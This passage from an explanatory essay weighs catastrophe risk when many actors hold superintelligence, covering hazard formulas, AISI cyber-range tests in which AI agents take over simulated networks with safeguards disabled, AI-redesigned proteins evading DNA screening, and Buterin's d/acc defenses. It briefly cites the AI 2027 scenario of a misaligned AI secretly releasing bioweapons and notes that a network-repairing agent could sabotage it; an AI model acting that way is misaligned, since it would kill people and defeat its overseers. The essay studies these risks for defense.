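The history of nuclear weapons gives some evidence about *p* for governments. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used it in war. If each state had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in any year, the probability of no use over that period would be about 60%. If the chance were 6 in 1,000, the probability would be about 5%. The record is consistent with the first row of the table, but it doesn't rule out a figure several times higher. No comparable record exists for individuals,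 because no private person has ever had a weapon on this scale.

The formula applies to accidents as well as deliberate harm. A careful holder whose system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of accidentally causing a catastrophe adds as much to the hazard as a government with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war.

### Sotos and the silence of the galaxy

John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, arrived at almost the same formula while trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. A physician who worked for the California National Guard, he let *E* be the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and *P* the chance each year that any one of them does it. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

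*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ

and the time until its end is as likely as not is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. Sotos has no separate term for defenses. Better defenses reduce *E*, because fewer people can mount an attack that would succeed. If *E* equals *N*(1 − *q*), the two formulas give nearly the same answer whenever *p* is small.

Sotos estimates that about two people could end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each of them must have less than a 0.035% chance of ending it in any year. To gauge how many people might one day be able to do it with biotechnology, he counted the names on papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. There were nearly 1.6 million, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. If a discovery gave 10,000 people the means, and each had a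 one in 10 million chance per year of using it, the chance that at least one of them had done so would reach 1% after about ten years. Writing such papers is a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon, and Sotos offers the count only as a rough proxy.

Sotos's more disturbing example is a future in which 200,000 hospitals employ a million people to engineer viruses that treat cancer. None of them set out to learn about weapons, but if their skills could also end civilisation, keeping the risk to 1% per decade would require each employee to have less than a one in a billion chance per year of misusing them. Sotos thinks this may be impossible, "given human nature".

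The number of holders may also grow. Sotos shows that if *E* rises at a continuous rate *r*, a period of *y* years shortens to ln(1 + *ry*)/*r*. At 2% a year, 700 years becomes about 135. Software could spread much faster. If the ten holders in the first row of the table doubled in number every year while *p* stayed the same, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 50% in less than 6 years instead of 69.

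Sotos also reports an earlier model, by Cooper (2013), which implies that civilisation would end almost immediately but small groups would live on for thousands of years. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, increasing by 2% a year, each with a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. These figures imply 1,000 releases in the first year, and 15 would be enough to reduce the population to about 300,000. Attacks would then happen only about once every 30 years, because so few people would be left to carry them out, and the survivors would roughly double their number between attacks. Cooper's result sounds more reassuring because he measured the time until extinction, which he defined as a population below 4,000, and this took 8,000 years on average.

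### Where the formula could mislead

Attempts to cause a catastrophe are unlikely to be independent. Bostrom expects that after one spectacular attack, more people would think of doing the same. For a given average number of attempts, clustering makes a year with none more likely, but it also means defenders have to deal with several at once.

More importantly, the failures of a defense are connected. If one attacker finds a way around a vaccine or a filter, everyone who copies the method will get around it too. With 80 people trying every year, each advised by a superintelligence, somebody would probably find any gap that existed. The standard of one failure in 80,000 attempts is therefore closer to a requirement that the defenses have no usable gap at all in 999 years out of 1,000. Nobody could confirm from experience that the defenses meet this standard, because at 80 attempts a year it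 would take a thousand years to reach 80,000.

Uncertainty about *p* makes long survival more likely than the table suggests. The second row has an average of one successful attack every ten years. If that rate were certain, the chance of getting through a century would be about 1 in 22,000. If the true rate were instead equally likely to be one or 19 attacks per hundred years, the average would be the same, but the chance of getting through a century would be about 18%, almost all of it from the case where the lower rate is correct. Critics who multiply guesses and conclude that doom is certain overstate what they know. Differences between holders make survival less likely, as Sotos notes, because one person who is sure to attack makes the catastrophe immediate however peaceful everyone else is.

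The value of *p* also changes with circumstances, and a government's depends partly on what it fears and stands to gain. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. It finds that states do best when defense has a large advantage, and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller. None of this applies to the apocalyptic residual, whose members aren't trying to make their states better off.

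Nielsen observes that science has greatly increased what one person can do over the past four centuries, yet violence between people has declined. A common explanation is that empathy, shared norms and institutions improved faster than weapons did. If that continued, *p* could keep falling as the number of holders rose. But the average level of violence is a poor guide to the rarest and most determined killers. Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, one of the most peaceful countries in the world, and was limited mainly by his weapons. Statistics on war have a similar weakness. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defense, so the long-run stability of death rates in war doesn't show that the balance rarely changes, as some writers have claimed.

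### Knowledge is not enough

An attacker needs knowledge, materials, equipment and a way to deliver the weapon. Sotos counts only people with all four. Designs for nuclear weapons have been fairly well known for decades, but uranium enrichment is so hard that only states have built bombs.

Controls on materials could therefore protect the world even if everyone had a superintelligent adviser. If they stopped 999 of every 1,000 would-be attackers in the case with eight billion holders, there would be 0.08 serious attempts a year instead of 80. Other defenses could then fail in about one of every 80 attempts, and the hazard would still be 0.1% a year. Two or three imperfect barriers could thus protect as well as one nearly perfect barrier, provided that the same trick didn't defeat them all.

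Superintelligence would also weaken these barriers. It could find a way to make a weapon from ordinary ingredients, as in Bostrom's story of the glass and the battery, or a cheaper way to produce the rare ones. For this reason, Bostrom thinks it would already be sensible to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. He also notes that a new weapon may at first need special equipment and skill, which would give governments several years to screen the few people who have them. A superintelligence might shorten this period to almost nothing by teaching the skill to everyone at once or directing robots that already had it.

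### When defenders gain too

So far *q* has been fixed, but it should rise with *N*, because if everyone has a superintelligence, the defenders have billions of them and the attackers perhaps a few dozen. Suppose the share of attempts that get through is proportional to 1/*N*ˢ. The hazard is then proportional to *N*¹⁻ˢ. More holders make the world safer if *s* is above 1 and more dangerous if *s* is below 1, even though each new holder improves the defenses a little.

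Nobody has measured *s*, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models to study a related question, namely what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One model covers software flaws that the developers don't know about. If there are *V* flaws, and an attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defenders find and repair *D* at random, the attacker ends up with an average of *A* × (*V* − *D*)/*V* flaws it can still exploit.

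Their other model describes an invasion across a border with ten points where the attacker might break through, each with room for a limited number of troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker crowds as many as possible into a few points. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice as many troops as the defender has there. The table shows how both models behave when the two sides invest equally. It assumes 10 flaws in the software and counts troops in units of the most that one point can hold.

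| Investment by each side | Flaws the attacker can still use | Troops that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides invest little, the defender leaves many gaps, and extra investment helps the attacker exploit them. With enough investment, the defender covers almost every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think better automated tools for finding flaws could follow this pattern, helping attackers until the tools become good enough for defenders to find nearly all the flaws.

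This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that spreading superintelligence could end well. But it also implies a dangerous period first, and nobody knows where on the curve the world would be when superintelligence arrived.

The result depends on assumptions that may fail for other weapons. The number of routes has to be limited, and the defender has to win at any point where both sides are fully prepared. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense is unlikely to meet these conditions, though defense against drone swarms may. Their software model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they use similar AI systems. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies don't have a fixed balance and that strategy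 and politics largely determine their effects, though AI and especially biotechnology are partial exceptions.

There may be far more ways to attack with biology than there are flaws in any program. Sotos calculates that the influenza A virus has about 880 million variants that differ from it in two letters of its genetic code. Only a tiny fraction would behave differently, but defenders have to protect against all of those. He also imagines a million possible attacks that each take defenders a year to solve. Civilisation would then be vulnerable for a million years, even though it solved every problem in turn. Superintelligence might cut the year to a day, but defenders would still have to manufacture the remedy, distribute it and persuade people to take it before the attack spread.

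Garfinkel and Dafoe also count how many flaws an attacker can use on average, which differs from the danger of a single catastrophe because a murderer may need only one flaw. If both sides find nine of the ten flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, down from the earlier 2.5, but still has a 90% chance of having found the one flaw the defender missed. The defenders' huge numerical advantage doesn't remove this problem. If each attack used one flaw chosen at random, letting only one attack in 80,000 succeed would require defenders to find and repair all but one in 80,000 of the flaws.

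### Harming a society and defeating it

A society that nobody could conquer may still be easy to harm. An invader needs enough troops to beat the army and occupy the country, but someone who only wants to kill people doesn't have to occupy anything. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men killed almost 3,000 people in the United States, though they had no chance of defeating it.

The commenter who replied to Felix thought this difference made cheap weapons desirable, but by the hazard formula such weapons could still kill millions of people a year. In the third row of the table, defenses stop 90% of 80 attempts a year, so eight succeed. If each destroyed one city of a million people and did no wider damage, the eight million deaths a year would be about 0.1% of humanity. At that rate it would take 150 years to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is 15%, even if nobody was born in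 that time. No army would be defeated, so by the commenter's standard the strongest powers would have survived.

After the first few cities were destroyed, most voters would probably support any government that promised to take the systems away from private holders and watch everyone closely enough to make sure nobody still had one. Wide possession could therefore lead to the kind of monopoly it was meant to prevent, after far less harm than the catastrophes in the formula.

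## What do cyber attacks and biology show about offense and defense so far?

If many actors have superintelligence, the danger depends heavily on how often defenses stop an attack. Nobody can measure that rate for weapons a superintelligence might invent. But today's AI systems already help both attackers and defenders in computer security, where researchers publish new measurements every few months. There is much less evidence in biology, partly because the most informative experiments would be unethical.

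### What people mean by "the balance"

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several things that writers on computer security might mean by the offense-defense balance, besides a comparison of costs. Some mean the temptation to attack, which is what interested Jervis. Others compare spending, and conclude that offense is winning if defenders' budgets grow faster than attackers'. Others look at the damage that attacks do, or at vulnerability, since a small state that could strike a large one's digital systems may gain influence without ever attacking. The balance can also mean inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

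These quantities can move in different directions. If a bank triples its security budget and then loses less to thieves, defense is doing worse when measured by spending but better when measured by losses. Some of these quantities are also hard to measure. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Hacking has played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests it offers attackers less than people had believed, but someone concerned mainly with stolen secrets might disagree.

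Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Defenders design and monitor the network, and they outnumber the attackers. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and face less bureaucracy. The arguments that an attacker must get through all the defenses and that an attacker needs only one success can both be true, because an attacker needs only one route into a network but has to pass every barrier along it. After considering how AI would affect each argument, Lohn concluded that computer security is too varied for a single answer.

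In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues also called it uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, because the same system can find flaws for either side. They expect the outcome to depend partly on choices about research funding, technical standards and who gets access to the models.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI, a British institute, tests AI systems on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In the earlier ranges, an AI agent started with access to the network and had to take it over without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and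 the next best model averaged 16.

| Date of report | Network | Defenses | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Weak, with nobody responding | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | The same | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems | Weak, with nobody responding | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
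| December 2026 | Zero Energy | Hardened, with automated protection but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. So the rise from three to six between April and May could be luck, although the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a range that no model had finished before. The December results are less uncertain, since a model that succeeds in all 12 of its runs very probably has a true success rate above 78%.

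Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm and did not plant any route to a takeover, so the models had to find their own. AISI said the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

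The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No human or AI team was there to respond to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls a floor on what the models can do.

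AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The test is therefore a good guide to what someone could do with an equally capable open-weight model, though not to what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects such open-weight models to exist during 2027. He warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

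None of these ranges had an AI defender, though most targets would have one in a world of broad diffusion. A median attack of 15 hours would give a capable defender plenty of time to notice it and cut the connection. A superintelligent attacker might need only minutes or leave no trace, so the results don't establish whether an attacker would beat an equally capable defender. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges, which would make the tests much more informative about diffusion.

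### How quickly the attackers improve

AISI also gives models shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It uses a model's successes to calculate a time horizon, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model moved the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests of software engineering, a related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5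 then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin.

These figures become unreliable for the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, so the test can't show how much further its abilities extend. Experts were timed on little more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest.

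Extending the curve to superintelligence would therefore be guesswork. It also wouldn't show whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, because a program's owner can use the same skill to find flaws. The speed still matters for defenders, because an organisation that reviews its security once a year could face attackers with six times the time horizon they had at the previous review.

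### Flaws found, repaired and exploited

The best evidence on AI as a defender comes from repairing software. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest between automated systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. The seven finalists together found 54 of these, or 77%, and repaired 43. The 77% is their combined total, although Bengio and colleagues credit it to one system. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them.

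Tests on the Firefox web browser show how quickly defenders' advantage can shrink. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as highly severe. Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to turn flaws into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Finding flaws was much easier than exploiting them, which helps defenders, who only need to find and fix them. A month later Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had produced 181 working attacks in a similar test. Both tests left out some of the browser's normal protections, so they exaggerate the danger to real users.

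For two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models for defence, looking for security flaws in a test copy of their own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This is one organisation's experience, and its staff are unusually skilled.

A software repair protects a system only after someone installs it. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 159 flaws that became newly known in the first quarter of 2025 to have been used by attackers. Attacks on 28% of them began before public disclosure or within a day of it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, over the year, owners fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in devices that connect company networks to the internet, and took a median of 32 days. Most flaws are never attacked, and VulnCheck counted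 only those that were, but a month is too long to leave the most dangerous flaws unrepaired.

AI could make this gap worse by helping attackers work out a flaw more quickly from its published patch, then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they can't patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

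The record of actual attacks is less clear than the test results. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 (down from 429 a year earlier) and judged 80 to be nationally significant (down from 204). If the centre counted the same way in both years, serious attacks fell while AI's hacking skills were improving faster than ever. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

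That may have changed by the end of the year. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase could partly reflect victims learning to recognise AI's involvement, and one month is a short period. But the rise came several months after the jump in test results, which fits the idea that criminals need time to get access to new models and learn to use them.

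Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Within two months Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack in a simulation, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues' finding that the balance between offense and defense is uncertain has held up better, because the later evidence includes record numbers of repairs as well as more capable attackers.

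### Why defenders may gain in the long run

A program's owner can search it for flaws before releasing it, with the full source code and as many attempts as her budget allows. An attacker often has to work without the code and avoid being noticed. The owner's repairs can also protect other people. If a million companies use the same component, they can all copy a repair to it at almost no cost. Both advantages would grow if powerful models were cheap, and they fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws.

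AI might also help remove whole classes of flaws at once. Bengio and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI could rewrite large programs to make them more secure. Programmers can go further and prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009 a group in Australia did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The work took around 20 person-years, including building the tools, so hardly anyone has done it for larger programs. Cheap superintelligent labour could make such proofs routine. This is the strongest reason to think that software, unlike some other targets, could become nearly impossible to attack through its code.

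But a proof covers only what the specification describes. Someone can still trick an employee into giving away a password, or exploit a fault in the hardware. In the NCSC's figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of those were deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, which better code would not stop.

Old equipment is a more immediate problem. Companies in energy and other essential industries run machines whose designers never expected them to be connected to the internet, and some can't be repaired, so their owners would have to replace them. A superintelligence could tell every owner what was wrong, but it couldn't make them spend the money. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement attributes many of Britain's weaknesses to "tech on the cheap".

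Defenders may also be unable to use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin describes an argument by Dave Chismon, another senior official at the NCSC, that an automated attacker can easily tell whether it has succeeded. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. They also work on live systems, so a faulty repair may cause the shutdown they wanted to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which takes time.

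Chismon's objection is partly about the reliability of current models. Managers might let a system act alone if it almost never made a harmful change and could first test every repair on an exact copy of the network. But the objection would still apply wherever the owner had reason to doubt the system's alignment, since an agent that can repair everything on a network can also sabotage it. A defender that must hesitate to trust its own AI is at a disadvantage against an attacker who doesn't care what else breaks.

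### Novices in a laboratory

On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, and AISI reports that the best AI models now score far higher. But AISI warns that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher. Making a pathogen also takes practical skill, which people mostly learn by doing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI can replace this experience. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models of the time. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Earlier experiments of this kind had been short or had ten or fewer participants.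 The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results before they learned which participants had used AI, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking answer.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a later analysis that pooled the separate tasks, people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped substantially or not at all.

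The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase with statistical confidence. The trial does show that most novices failed with or without the models, so practical skill was still a barrier in 2025.

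*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month by Zhang and colleagues, reports a larger effect. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted. The models often did better still working alone, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the most from them. If the main obstacle is hands-on work, that would explain why AI helped a lot on a computer and only a little in the laboratory.

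Neither experiment used the models of late 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A trial of novices also can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill and may instead be held back by knowledge or planning.

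The laboratory trial is even less informative about superintelligence. Its participants followed procedures that human experts had developed, with advice from a chatbot. The trial is reassuring about the present, but a superintelligence would probably lower the barrier it found, because it would be much better at inventing procedures and teaching them.

### Screening DNA orders

People who need specific DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. Many of these companies check the customer's identity and compare the order against lists of dangerous sequences. This screening is one of the few points where a defender can stop an attacker before a weapon exists, and it works no matter how much the attacker knows.

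Wittmann and colleagues, led by researchers at Microsoft, tested this defense against AI in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025). They used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants, and ran these through the software that companies use for screening. The software often missed them. The researchers privately told the software's makers and helped them improve it, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been dangerous.

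The repair was encouraging because the researchers found the weakness before any attacker was known to have used it, and screening companies could install the fix like any other software update. But 3% is a large gap if attackers can try many variants, and screening doesn't cover every supplier. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen their orders, and the consortium estimates that they account for about 80% of the market. In the hazard formula, a barrier that attackers can avoid by choosing another supplier does little to raise the share of attempts that fail.

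Screening also depends on recognising danger. The variants resembled proteins on the lists, at least in their structure. If a superintelligence designed something harmful that resembled nothing known, screeners would need a system that could predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Diffusion would give them that system too, so offense and defense might stay balanced here. But someone with a superintelligence and a machine for making DNA at home would avoid screening altogether.

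### Mirror life

Mirror life is biologists' most cited example of a threat with no ready defense. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

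In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), 38 scientists argued that nobody should make mirror cells, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating such cells. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators couldn't digest it. With few natural enemies, it might spread through soil, water and living hosts. The group could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

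Some drugs might work against mirror bacteria, and chemists could develop others, but these would mainly protect the people who received them. Nobody could give antibiotics to every forest and insect population, or easily replace failed crops, so a society might lose much of its food supply even if it could treat every patient.

The group inferred its conclusions, since no mirror bacterium exists to test. One might grow poorly, because much of the food in the environment has the wrong handedness for it, though some nutrients have no handedness. The scientists thought that creating one was at least a decade away and would require large investments and several technical advances.

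Mirror life is closer than most examples to what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, though nobody knows how to make it. People could describe the danger years before anyone could create it, and the few laboratories with the relevant skills could agree to stop. If a superintelligence shortened that lead time from a decade to months, and many people had one, all of them would have to agree to stop.

### Repairs that can be copied and repairs that can't

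Software makers can send a repair to computers worldwide within hours. The delays come when owners have to install it or replace machines that can't accept it. AI could shorten many of those delays because most of the work is processing information. An attack on software is also information, so attackers and defenders can both copy what works.

Defenders in biology don't have this advantage. In January 2020, the American company Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved only those two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. A year after the authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

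It might also have predicted side effects accurately enough to shorten the trials, and planned better factories. But someone would still have had to build the factories, fill the vials and persuade people to accept the injections. Better ventilation protects people against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, but it takes even longer to spread because workers have to install it building by building.

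In software, an attack and its repair can spread at about the same speed. But a pathogen copies itself, so an infection may double every few days while defenders have to manufacture each dose. Holders of superintelligence could narrow this gap by using machine labour to build factories, stockpiles and clean-air systems before an attack.

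## Can shared defenses make wide possession safe without a central enforcer?

Holders of superintelligence could build defenses like these without first agreeing on who should be in charge. Vitalik Buterin has developed this idea further than other supporters of diffusion. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technology, especially the kinds that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He credits the underlying idea, that society should favor defensive inventions over offensive ones, to earlier writers in the effective altruism movement, who called it differential technology development.

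### Why Buterin links defense to freedom

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued that people govern themselves more freely in places that are hard to attack. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks its mountains are a large part of why it survived. He says the same of the hill peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, who long lived outside any state's control. He sees the reverse on the open Eurasian steppe. The pattern has exceptions, because good defenses may allow a society to rule itself without ensuring that it does so well. Afghanistan's mountains, for example, have frustrated several invaders without producing a liberal government.

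His other argument is that groups without a leader are bad at punishing people. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a fund that shares out money partly according to how many people donate to each project. When some Twitter influencers received large sums, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share, and many participants hated the idea. He noticed that even very democratic organisations tend to leave decisions about punishment to a central board. Good defenses make those decisions less necessary. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, nobody has to go after the people who spread a disease. A world with many holders of superintelligence would have no central board, so it would work best where it rarely had to decide whom to punish.

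Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), considers the results of giving up one part of the programme. Spreading technology widely while neglecting defense may avoid a dictatorship for a while, but it creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in power for good. Putting defense under central control is risky because the centre is often the source of the danger. As an example, he mentions the possibility, still disputed, that research funded by several governments caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Those who try to stop technological progress will lose to whoever cheats. Buterin's support for diffusion is conditional, because he agrees with its critics that spreading powerful AI in a world that favours attackers would end badly.

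### What d/acc would build

Buterin divides defenses into those that protect physical things and those that protect information. He splits the physical defenses into large-scale protection and biology, and the information defenses by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about a thief who breaks into a digital wallet, so he calls protection against thieves cyber defense. They often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, so he calls protection against falsehoods info defense. In 2025 he added a scale from "survive" to "thrive", because the same invention often helps people do both. Solar panels and batteries, for instance, provide clean power and keep a town running when the grid fails.

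| Domain | What Buterin would build | How it would protect people | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Local production of necessities, satellite internet | People could live through a collapse of supply chains, which he expects to cause most deaths in a nuclear war | An attack that destroys the local systems too |
| Biology | Clean indoor air, fast tests, open-source vaccines | Diseases would spread too slowly to become epidemics | A threat to crops or soil |
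| Cyber | Isolated programs, secure chips, mathematically checked code | An intruder in one program could not reach the others | Someone who tricks the user |
| Information | Public fact-checking, prediction markets, personal AI advisers | People would find out when someone was misleading them | A persuader who reaches people without these tools |

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected would cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. An epidemic dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 people per case in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring it down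 to between 0.7 and 1. Buterin gives 10 to 20 as his rough range, and at 10 measles would still spread, so his claim that these measures would stop even measles holds only near the top of the range.

Much also depends on how many buildings get the equipment. If clean air reached only half of the places where people infect one another, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the total reduction would be about sevenfold. That would easily stop a disease like the first strain of Covid-19, which infected about three people per case, but not one as contagious as measles. Someone designing a pathogen with a superintelligence's help would presumably try to make it highly contagious.

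To defend people against a superintelligent persuader, Buterin would give each person an AI on her own device, loyal to her and only slightly weaker than the persuader, that points out manipulation. A Taiwanese app that checks suspicious messages on the user's phone is an early, modest example. He admits that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very difficult, so he would begin with the politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most. The plan assumes that spotting a manipulation takes less intelligence than inventing it. That is true of many frauds, but nobody knows whether it would be true of a superintelligence's arguments.

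It is also unclear who would pay for shared defenses. Clean air in a railway station protects travellers who never paid for it, and a company that gives up control over its product has less to sell. Buterin reports that the leading projects in most areas of d/acc are proprietary. He has spent years designing ways to fund work that benefits everyone, and has also proposed making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a disaster. Liability would give every owner of a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it, and officials would not have to decide in advance which AI systems are dangerous.

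### Defense also needs diffusion

In 2025, Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses hardly change. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps, sensors and filters in buildings.

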